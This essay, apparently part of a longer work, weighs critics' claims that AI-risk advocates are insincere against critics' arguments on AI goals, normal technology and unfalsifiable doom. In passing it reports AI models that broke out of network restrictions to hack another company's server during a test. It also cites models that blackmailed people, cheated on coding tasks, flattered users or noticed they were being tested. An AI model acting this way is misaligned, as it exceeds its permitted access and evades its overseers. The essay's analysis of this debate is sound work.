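Advocates have argued about this history among themselves for years. Yudkowsky has said that the launch of OpenAI badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Some advocates blamed Christiano for helping develop a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, because it made ChatGPT much more useful and so attracted money to the field. He replied that the method had sped up progress only a little and that safety research needed it. Grace, who leads the survey, argued in a 2022 essay that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it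 down.

Amodei defends himself by arguing that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which competitors have to match its safety work. His time at OpenAI shows how difficult that can be. In 2017 he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander tells the story to show that Amodei's concern was real long before he had his own company. The story also supports Torres's argument, because Amodei could be sincere and still spend years helping OpenAI compete before leaving to found a competitor.

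### When a single label is accurate

Treating people as one group is accurate when a charge concerns something they did together. Tallinn, Amodei and Musk all helped to start or fund companies they thought might be dangerous, and critics can ask all three to explain why. Ties between people also make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky were discussing AI with each other a decade ago and did not reach their views independently.

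The label misleads when a criticism concerns a financial stake or an action that only some of the people share. A critic can fairly ask how Tallinn's investment in Anthropic affects his support for campaign groups, but can't ask the same of Russell, who never funded the company. Cal Newport's argument that companies must stop if they believe their own warnings applies to Amodei, who could stop building more powerful models, but not to Aguirre, who has been asking him to stop.

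## How advocates defended their sincerity

In an October 2026 essay, the fullest defense of the people who warn about AI, Alexander argued that their warnings are not a corporate plot. He called the charges of marketing, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside, several company leaders said the same things before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The 2024 survey of AI researchers supports the first reason, but the other two are less well supported. Other advocates have pointed to people who risked money to speak, gone back to arguing about the danger, or accused the critics of having motives of their own.

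### What Amodei and Altman said before they had companies

Alexander's evidence about Dario Amodei begins with a meeting on October 27, 2013, when Amodei was a biophysics postdoc at Stanford. Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and graduate student Jacob Steinhardt met Eliezer Yudkowsky and a colleague from his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to discuss its strategy.

The record shows that Amodei was seriously discussing AI risk before he could profit from it, but not that he was giving "the exact same warnings" as today, which is how Alexander describes the leaders' early statements. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky described an AI that tries to maximize the number of smiling faces and covers the universe with them instead of making people happy. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible and thought it should not be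 too hard to examine what was going on inside an AI that only answered questions.

In Open Philanthropy's edited transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei agreed that an error could distort a system's purpose when it modified itself. But he doubted that an AI would "necessarily be dangerous" just because nobody could understand exactly how its parts worked. He was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about other people, and pointed out that NASA took the risk of asteroids seriously. He advised MIRI to explain in plain English why people should care about the problems it worked on.

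By July 2017 Amodei was closer to his present position. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies competed to develop AI first and neglected safety. He worked at OpenAI by then, so a critic could say that his worries grew with his stake in the industry. But AI had also improved a great deal over the previous four years, and his early doubts make it hard to see him as someone who simply absorbed Yudkowsky's ideology.

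Sam Altman was much more alarmed in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which he published in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch. Like Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he recommended, he thought a superhuman machine could wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such machines would be dangerous but assume that they would never arrive or were certainly very far off.

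Altman's fear of AI and his financial interests were connected even before OpenAI existed. He ran Y Combinator and invested in startups. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported on the June 2015 interview in which Altman joked about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first. In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and mentioned that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

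These records rule out the theory that Amodei and Altman invented their concern to sell chatbots. They are much weaker evidence that what either man has said since is sincere, because someone can hold a belief honestly for ten years and still exaggerate it before raising money or play it down before a vote in Congress.

### Who gave something up

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is the most famous example of an advocate leaving a company. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company", but this became true of Hinton only when he resigned, after ten years at Google. He was 75 and had other reasons to retire, and there seems to be no public figure for what leaving cost him. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he has spoken without an employer to protect since 2023, but weaker evidence of a financial sacrifice.

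Daniel Kokotajlo took a much clearer risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

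Kokotajlo refused, which by Alexander's account put $2 million at risk. Kokotajlo said he was unsure how to value the equity, but thought it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. According to Getahun in Business Insider, Altman said after Piper's report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the clause. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity.

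In some retellings, Kokotajlo lost the money he had risked, but Alexander says only that the refusal "could have" cost him $2 million. The outcome doesn't make Kokotajlo's decision weaker evidence of sincerity, because he didn't know it when he decided. But he might have expected some help. When he described his decision online, another member of the AI safety community offered to try to raise money to replace part of what he stood to lose. A community that admires sacrifice can also reward it with a better reputation.

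In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalled that he had read books about AI safety and talked to people about it without taking it seriously. After ChatGPT came out, he realized that AI was moving faster than he had expected, and he began to think about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. Greed does not explain a change of mind that came from concern for his family. That concern explains only why he started paying attention, and whether he was right depends on the arguments he went on to make.

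### Why sincere people might keep building

Resignations also expose those who stay to questions about their sincerity. If Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he meant what he said, critics can ask whether colleagues who voice the same fears but keep their jobs and shares mean it too.

Alexander answered this two weeks after his essay on corporate plots. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he opposed a strategy he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which would oblige worried companies to stop and worried employees to quit. He would prefer a global pause, perhaps for decades. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies most concerned about safety to get as far ahead as they can and then pause together for as long as their lead lasts. A six-month lead would give them six months to use very advanced AI to study how to make superintelligence safe before a less careful company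 caught up. Someone who believes in this backup plan could sincerely fear AI and still work at Anthropic.

Other advocates were not persuaded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He also thought that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September supports this view, at least for getting attention.

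Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought sincerity made the companies look worse. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he imagined someone who learns that superintelligence might be able to destroy the world in less than three years, and that the people building it believe this and are going ahead as fast as they can. That person would naturally wonder whether the builders were "some kind of death cult". Buterin called Alexander one of his heroes, but thought Alexander's backup plan was in practice the same as a cruder plan for American dominance, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys rush to build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do.

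Buterin's objection shows the limits of sincerity as a defense. An executive who only pretends to fear extinction is dishonest, but his product may be harmless. If he means it, he is knowingly gambling with other people's lives, so the public has more reason to want him stopped. Alexander has to reply that the gamble is the least bad one available, which is a claim about AI and international politics more than about anyone's character.

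### Whether a plot would be foolish

Alexander's third reason is that the alleged plots would work very badly. Swoboda and colleagues had similarly answered the charge of distraction by arguing that frightened politicians may regulate more. Other advocates add that governments would surely accept higher costs to prevent extinction than to prevent biased image generators, so a company trying to protect its profits would do better to talk about bias.

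Whether a company would profit from using warnings of danger as marketing depends on how much they raise the chance of regulation. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and a frightening warning would add 2%, or $20 billion, by making its product sound powerful. The warning would also make governments more likely to pass a law that would halve the company's value. If it raises the probability of such a law by five percentage points, the expected loss is about $25 billion, which is more than the gain. If it raises the probability by three points, the expected loss is about $15 billion, and the company profits from the warning. These figures are invented, and an executive would have to guess the real ones.

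Some readers have objected online that many people find extinction so far-fetched that they hear a warning as boasting, so a company can enjoy the publicity without expecting anyone to act on the warning. This is a good objection for 2023, but it fits the fall of 2026 less well, when lawmakers were calling for regulation and company leaders kept warning. Another objection is that a company worried about humanity's fate would not spend enormous sums trying to win the market. This is a version of Buterin's complaint, and Alexander's backup plan is an answer to it, though it doesn't satisfy everyone.

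A company may also invite regulation because it expects to help write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. His position makes sense because a warning can lead to weak rules as well as strict ones. Someone can believe the danger is real, want the government to act and still distrust the companies' proposals.

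Alexander is right that inventing a danger of extinction would be a strange way to make money, and the argument counts strongly against a secret plan that all the companies share. But companies often do foolish things, and an executive may exaggerate a danger he believes in without any plan, so "clearly false" is too strong for the milder charge of exaggeration.

### Bengio's return to the arguments

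Bengio mostly avoided the subject of his own motives. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he grouped skeptics by belief and replied to each group in turn. Some of his answers repeat the standard case for AI risk, but others add to it.

To people who think human-level AI is decades away, he replied, much as Russell had, that preparation takes time too, since laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to create. He also doubted that people would be safe just because AI could not match every human ability. He argued that an AI that matched the best people at AI research alone would be enough to put people at risk, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and so multiply its research staff.

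Bengio answered people who trust companies to build only well-behaved systems by arguing that developers can't write down everything that is unacceptable, so they give the AI a main goal and an approximate safety rule in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve the goal without breaking the rule under any reading, there is no problem. If the two conflict, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it may find a reading that keeps to the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. Corporate lawyers do this with tax and environmental law. Legislators can close a loophole after lawyers find it, but Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to correct a superintelligent system.

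He also answered people who had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it "would suck all the air out of the room". He wrote that people in a democracy have many discussions at once, and that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in forced labor.

Readers can check Bengio's reasoning without trusting him, which is the best reply to criticism of the motives behind an argument. His essay is more open to attack where he says that, with stakes so high, people who see nothing to worry about need very strong evidence. Someone could demand the same for any imaginable disaster. Bengio answers that the basic case against AI is already compelling. Critics such as David Thorstad, who find gaps in that case, are therefore addressing the right question.

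Alexander had less patience with the critics than Bengio did. In September 2026 he challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate because he thought Pinker's social media posts contained personal attacks. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), Pinker accepted that the dangers of AI were real but argued that "doomerism" might be counterproductive. He also denied having attacked anyone, apologized for any offense and listed his reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" before turning to his arguments. Pinker continued the exchange in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay on intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality,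 which the two men could discuss without settling who had insulted whom.

### Accusations against the critics

Alexander's essay on corporate plots notes in parentheses that Yann LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried", and leaves readers to infer a motive. But LeCun was already dismissing fears of AI in 2019, years before he had the company, so the defense Alexander gives Amodei also applies to LeCun. LeCun worked for Facebook in 2019 and Amodei worked for OpenAI in 2017, but neither job shows that the opinion was dishonest.

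Bengio briefly did something similar when he wrote that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with "a vested financial interest". He was fairer than Alexander, because he had just answered the argument itself. He wrote that a breakthrough that doubled life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying, and that it would be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later". The financial interest was also relevant because, if a company collects the profits and everyone shares the risk, it can be rational for the company to take risks that are bad for the public, as he said had happened with fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide.

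The most detailed accusation came from Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He identified dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged right after the resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with the White House, Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. He concluded that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

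Johnston admits that AI safety groups are also well funded and deserve skepticism, and that some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry. Because he started by searching for particular attacks, his figures don't measure how much skepticism about AI risk comes from people with money at stake. The sudden increase also does not prove coordination, since everyone was reacting to the same news.

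Johnston has to look at money and connections because he is asking whether an industry is behind a campaign that presents itself as ordinary public doubt. He would be making the mistake that advocates complain about if he were using this evidence to show that AI is dangerous.

Motives also matter for predicting what a company will do. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of Parliament that companies are racing partly because they think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and partly from a "desire to make tons of money", according to the record on openparliament.ca. A critic who thinks AI is harmless could accept what he said about greed. Krueger added that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, and that many of them had said so publicly. He argued that governments should control the supply of advanced chips rather than wait for companies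 to stop by themselves.

### What advocates conceded and changed

Some advocates accept that their community was too close to the AI companies. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the AI safety community, describes "its lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" as part of a wider reluctance to challenge powerful institutions. A few people did criticize the companies earlier. In 2023 Alexander compared OpenAI's plans for safe AI to a hypothetical statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want, but only once climate change becomes a real threat. When Akash shared that piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader urged effective altruists to set aside their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". Another wrote that the AI safety community had created the race to build AGI.

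A harsher complaint is that some effective altruists chose their public statements for strategic effect instead of saying what they thought. Other advocates, including Alexander, dispute this. If the complaint is true, it damages the defense of sincerity more than any salary does, because listeners can't take even honest people's words at face value. Listeners still wouldn't know whether the danger was being overstated or understated, since someone trying to seem reasonable might understate it.

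Public criticism of the companies has become much more common. In June 2025 Johnston's group and another watchdog released the "OpenAI Files", which collected concerns about the company's leadership and safety failures. They concluded that OpenAI "could one day meet" the high standards it should, but only after serious changes (quoted in Nolan, 2025). In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose supporters include former OpenAI employees, called the company's restructuring "a major loss for the public". It also examined whether the committee meant to have the power to halt the release of an unsafe model was doing its job. Such criticism makes it difficult to argue that these groups warn of AI risk to help OpenAI sell its products.

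Changes in funding are harder to judge. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free computing credits. That removes an obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models. Many other groups that turn down company money rely on the same few donors.

The least convincing change advocates have made is to distance themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired that she did not identify with the term. She may well have meant it, but she is married to Karnofsky, and critics reasonably care more about relationships and money than about what people call themselves. A full account of those ties would have answered the charge better.

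### Whether anyone was persuaded

The resignation and the warnings that followed it got people's attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggests that AI gained more prominence in the public's mind in one week of September 2026 than over the previous year. But people can pay attention to a warning without believing it. President Trump, for example, posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The poll did not measure whom people trusted or whether any defense of the advocates had changed their opinion.

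An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could show people the same warning from an executive, a professor and a former employee who had risked his shares, then tell some of them about Amodei's conversation in 2013 or the clause in OpenAI's exit agreement. If the defenses work, people who read them should trust the speaker more. They might not also become more worried about AI, and at least one prominent critic did not.

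Within two days, Dave Karpf responded to Coxon and Evan Hubinger in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He wrote that their statements were not just marketing hype and that people inside the companies really did believe they might end humanity. But he added that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them", since practically the whole AI safety community also belonged to the rationalist community. Karpf is right that sincerity is not enough reason to believe them, and no resignation could refute that. But his claim about the AI safety community is too sweeping, because it leaves out Hinton, Bengio and most of the academics who report similar fears in surveys.

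## What motive criticism concedes and what it leaves unanswered

Dave Karpf accepted that people inside AI companies believe their own warnings, but still saw no reason to share that belief. Conversely, a critic could prove that every executive who spoke of extinction was lying to raise money, and all five premises of the argument for AI risk might still be true. Some charges about motive, however, commit critics to a view of the technology, and a few critics have defended that view in detail.

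### The charges and the premises

The five premises concern, in order, how capable AI can become, whether its goals will match the intended ones, whether it would have reasons to resist shutdown, whether people could correct it in time, and whether the result could be a catastrophe.

| Charge | What the critic claims | Premises it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing, strong version | AI is much weaker than the companies say | Premise 1, if AI will also stay weak |
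| Marketing, mild version | Warnings help sales, whether or not they are true | None |
| Distraction | Warnings draw attention away from present harms | None |
| Regulatory capture | Companies use warnings to get rules that protect them | None |
| Ideology | People believe the warnings because of their worldview | None |
| Donor influence | A few rich people pay for the warnings | None |

Strictly speaking, even the strong version of the marketing charge is about today's products. A company could exaggerate what its 2026 model can do and still be right that a later one will outthink people. To deny premise 1, a critic must also claim that nobody will build such a machine, as Newport does in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. The New Republic's headline, *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, is closer to the mild version, because "also" leaves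 room for the warnings to be true.

The other charges could be true whether or not the danger is real. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts people from data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. People could be neglecting those things and still be right to fear a future system. Members of a cult can hold a true belief, and a donor can pay people to study a real threat.

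Jones conceded something when he called the existential threat "very real", but advocates should not take motive criticism alone as agreement. A critic who says only that Anthropic profits from fear has conceded nothing, just as a defendant who argues that a court has no jurisdiction has not admitted to the crime. The critic may think the premises are false and too silly to discuss, but he has not given anyone a reason to reject them.

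### Weak machines and powerful owners

Some critics believe both that AI is too stupid to threaten humanity and that its owners are gaining dangerous power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples of the first belief. The magazine n+1 called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing, and the Atlantic writer Tyler Austin Harper argued that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. The article criticizes the left for deciding to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once.

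If AI systems can't do much, it is hard to see how owning them could make anyone powerful. The best reply is that power can come from how people use a system, regardless of how capable it is. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, mention people losing their visas because AI tools flagged something they had said. This can happen even if the software doesn't understand what they said, as long as officials act on its output.

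In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of language models, writes that AI is not yet reliable enough for mass surveillance or unsupervised drones. He suspects that hype, which the "doomers" made worse, helps explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic so hard to allow such uses. If he is right, exaggerating what AI can do has made an unreliable technology more dangerous.

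In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the designer, programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues that AI will further concentrate capital and gradually corrode liberal democracy, perhaps irreversibly, even if it works exactly as intended and nobody acts with malice. This outcome comes close to existential risk, except that a few people would be in control instead of a machine.

The two beliefs are therefore consistent, but critics who defend them by saying that mediocre software can do so much damage once institutions depend on it can't dismiss a warning just because the software is not really intelligent. People might also find it hard to withdraw a system that runs their hospitals or their army, so premise 4 could come true in an ordinary way. Blix and Glimmer, who are hostile to the industry, seem to see this problem. They think that describing AI as hype, or "doomerism" as advertising,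 is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

Someone can distrust the companies without doubting the technology. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, accepts that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take every claim from the AI labs at face value. But he thinks current methods are on track for artificial general intelligence "with all the associated risks", and that skepticism has warped the judgment of many people on the left.

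### How greed could add to the danger

A critic who thinks AI companies are greedy has reason both to discount their warnings and to worry more. d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, calls the company's claims about averting an apocalypse pious and concludes that its trillion-dollar share sale brings an apocalypse closer. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes extinction. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but wants someone to intervene because he considers the people pursuing it "far too weird" to act reasonably.

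An example with invented numbers shows how greed could matter. A safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do $1 trillion of damage, so the safeguard is worth $10 billion to the world. But the shareholders of a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $500 million to them, and a company that cares only about its shareholders will skip it.

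Greed makes premises 2 and 4 more plausible, because a company rushing to make money will check its models less thoroughly and leave people less time to correct them, though it doesn't prove that such an accident is possible. Greed also gives companies some reason to be careful, since customers want software that does what they ask. But anyone who thinks executives would make up a catastrophe for money has little reason to trust them to run expensive safety tests.

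### Seymour's argument that language models have no goals

Richard Seymour combined the charge of marketing with one of the more developed arguments about the danger. Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of his Jacobin essay, attacks premises 2 and 3 together. His reasoning has four steps:

1. The case for AI risk needs a system with goals that really cause its behavior and can give rise to further goals, such as staying switched on.
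2. A language model is a fixed mathematical function that a computer runs each time someone uses it. It has no inner life and does not actively persist over time.
3. When researchers say that a model has a goal, they are describing a regularity in what it does, because the description helps them predict it.
4. A regularity is not a cause, so it can't generate new goals.

Step 3 relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess player may find it useful to think that a program wants to protect its queen, without believing it really wants anything. Seymour thinks a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, and that "criti-hype" works by shifting from using goals as convenient descriptions to treating them as real causes.

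He is right that the two are different, but the case for AI risk only needs a system that picks actions leading to some result and picks different ones when something gets in the way, whether or not it wants things as people do. A thermostat barely does this. It keeps the heating on if someone opens a window, but it will never shut the window or hide the key. A machine that did would be a problem for anyone who wanted fresh air, whatever was going on inside it.

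Advocates have made much the same reply. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., summarizes a chapter of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as arguing that machines can steer the world toward a particular state without any human-like parts. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov had no inner life either. Seymour could call its plan to win an observed regularity, but that would not change the result.

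Step 4 also has a gap, because the computation that produces a regularity has effects even if the regularity itself has none. If that computation leads a system to look for ways to finish a task, it can also lead the system to acquire a password or disable a monitor while working on the task.

Seymour's own example illustrates this. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on hacking exercises, with some of their safeguards relaxed. It had connected them to a harness, software that lets a model run commands and work autonomously through a long task. The models inferred that a server at the company Hugging Face held the answers, got around the restrictions on their network access, and broke into the server. Seymour writes that they did what OpenAI had instructed and that "nothing went rogue". He blames OpenAI for being sloppy in its competition with Anthropic.

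The break-in can be explained without malice, and Seymour is right to blame OpenAI. But OpenAI had asked the models only to solve exercises. They attacked another company because that led to the answers, though OpenAI's restrictions were supposed to block that route. This is close to what premises 2 and 3 predict, and it happened without any goal in Seymour's sense.

He makes a better point when he grants that treating a model as if it had goals predicts well "in a range of tested circumstances", which leaves open how it behaves elsewhere. A model whose apparent goal changes when a user rewords the request is unlikely to carry out a secret plan lasting months. Premise 3 is much weaker if models' apparent goals are that unstable. Researchers can test how stable those goals are without settling whether a model has an inner life. But instability would also make it harder for developers to predict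 what their models will do.

Other critics combine an argument with a history of the idea. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates to Vernor Vinge's science fiction and call it a "scandal" that a dream of the 1990s still shapes them. They also argue that artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". This argument, unlike the history, could give readers a reason to doubt that AI will escape human institutions.

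### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to the advocates' view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world. They think both utopian and dystopian writers go wrong by imagining AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

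They mainly dispute premise 4. They expect people and organizations to adopt AI slowly enough to keep control of it. A system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a machine that badly misunderstood its instructions would probably fail long before it could do catastrophic harm.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. It also tells readers who came around to its thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood the thesis, which does not depend on AI models staying weak. A better model therefore does not refute it.

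In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan went further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They charted opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years score high on potential and low on bottlenecks. Kapoor and his colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same corner, because those critics concentrate on slowing the technology and say little about making society more resilient.

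They want to take both seriously and give medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it repeatedly. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

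None of this requires a guess about anyone's motives, and readers can dispute it on its merits. One objection is that many bottlenecks are missing where advocates most expect trouble. A hospital needs approval to use a new drug, but an AI company can let its own models do research without anyone's permission, and a criminal with a hacking tool doesn't have to wait for regulators. Another objection is that a model might behave well in unimportant jobs because it detects that people are still testing it.

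Advocates can also slip into motive criticism. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, begins by suggesting that the 2025 essay it answers is popular because people would like it to be true, "myself included". That may be why some readers like the essay, but wishful thinking doesn't make a view false, and the reply sensibly goes on to discuss what oliviahelens considers the essay's flaws.

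### Unfalsifiable stories of doom

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate jobs, attacked the advocates more sharply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences and kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and his colleagues made four main objections, mostly to premises 2 and 4.

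The dispute began with evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list AI models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler. Barnett and his colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the examples are poor evidence of alien drives.

They also complain that no observation seems to count against the theory. Models are usually friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares say this shows little, because companies train them to seem friendly. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

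Their third objection is to an analogy with evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the method used to train AI models, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. They think this is more like upbringing, in which a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too.

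Finally, they deny that people will have only one chance to get superintelligence right. Developers can learn from mistakes at each of the many stages between a harmless program and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft is at a middle stage, since nobody could easily shut it down but it can't take over the world. OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

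The reply to the first objection is that human drives are not safe either. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that one person with superhuman intelligence might also be a disaster, because their preferences would differ from everyone else's. This supports the general worry about AI, but not the book's stronger claim about alien minds.

Another reader answered the point about training by saying that gradient descent changes every parameter but follows a fairly simple measure of success, so developers have less control than the method suggests. A third reader cited a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The reader argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such failures, because researchers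 already knew about them. Yudkowsky's critics have a fair point there, but the experiment is also a good small example of premise 2.

On the fourth objection, advocates agree that practice on weak systems helps, but reply that developers will still eventually face a system that could win a conflict with them, and can't be sure that what worked before will work then. S.K. adds that current models can often tell when someone is testing them, and would have no reason to attempt an escape they could not complete. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the behavior of a moderately dangerous system reveals about a very dangerous one, and nobody has enough evidence to be sure.

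Some advocates reply that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. If optimists and pessimists both expect AI to be helpful until it is strong enough to take over, then helpful AI today can't show which of them is right. Their opponents answer that people who are nearly certain of disaster should be able to make surprising predictions before it arrives. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a partly sympathetic response to the Mechanize essay, accepts the demand for a theory with testable predictions and is wary of assigning high probabilities to doom, but does not treat the essay as a strong reason to stop worrying. That seems right, because the objection weakens Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster much more than a 10% estimate of the risk.

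Some advocates do make specific predictions. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write, describes an AI killing almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker opened his November essay with that passage and finds it absurd, but the forecast gives a date, so readers will be able to check it.

Barnett and his colleagues call the book's method "theology", meaning that it reasons at length about imaginary beings without testing anything. That is a narrower charge than calling AI risk a cult, and they say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares just by calling them religious leaders. Some opponents of Barnett's group were less careful. One reader in the AI safety community lost interest in engaging with the group because he thought they had made dishonest arguments to excuse their company, Mechanize. The company does stand to gain if people stop worrying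 about AI, but that doesn't affect whether its founders' point about gradient descent is right.

### What the 2026 results changed

Seymour wrote in September 2026 that language models can't "hack" anything and merely continue a sequence of text. On December 1 the British government's AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The testers had not planted a way in, and the models found routes the testers had not intended. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the public versions would do. But it is no longer reasonable to dismiss such systems on the grounds that they only predict text.

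Claims that AI can manage only short, simple tasks have aged just as badly, since the tasks models can finish keep getting longer. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities AI research requires are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Harper's claim that models do not understand anything may still be true, depending on what "understand" means, but it is no longer much of a guide to what they can do.

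These results support premise 1 but don't prove it, because progress remains uneven. Newsroom America notes that METR's models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended work. It also mentions an earlier, heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI can speed up research considerably before it can do all of the research itself.

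The hacking test also bears on the dispute over gradual progress. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and its successors passed every time. The test would have given little warning to developers who relied on learning from intermediate stages. But a test that records only success or failure can make steady improvement look like a jump, and Sol may have come closer to passing than its score suggests.

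The results provide much less evidence about premises 2 to 5. The institute wanted the models to break in, so their success shows skill, not an unintended goal. Neither set of tests measured whether a model would resist shutdown, or whether people could correct it if it did. David Thorstad could accept every score and still argue that advocates have not shown why a capable system would seek power.
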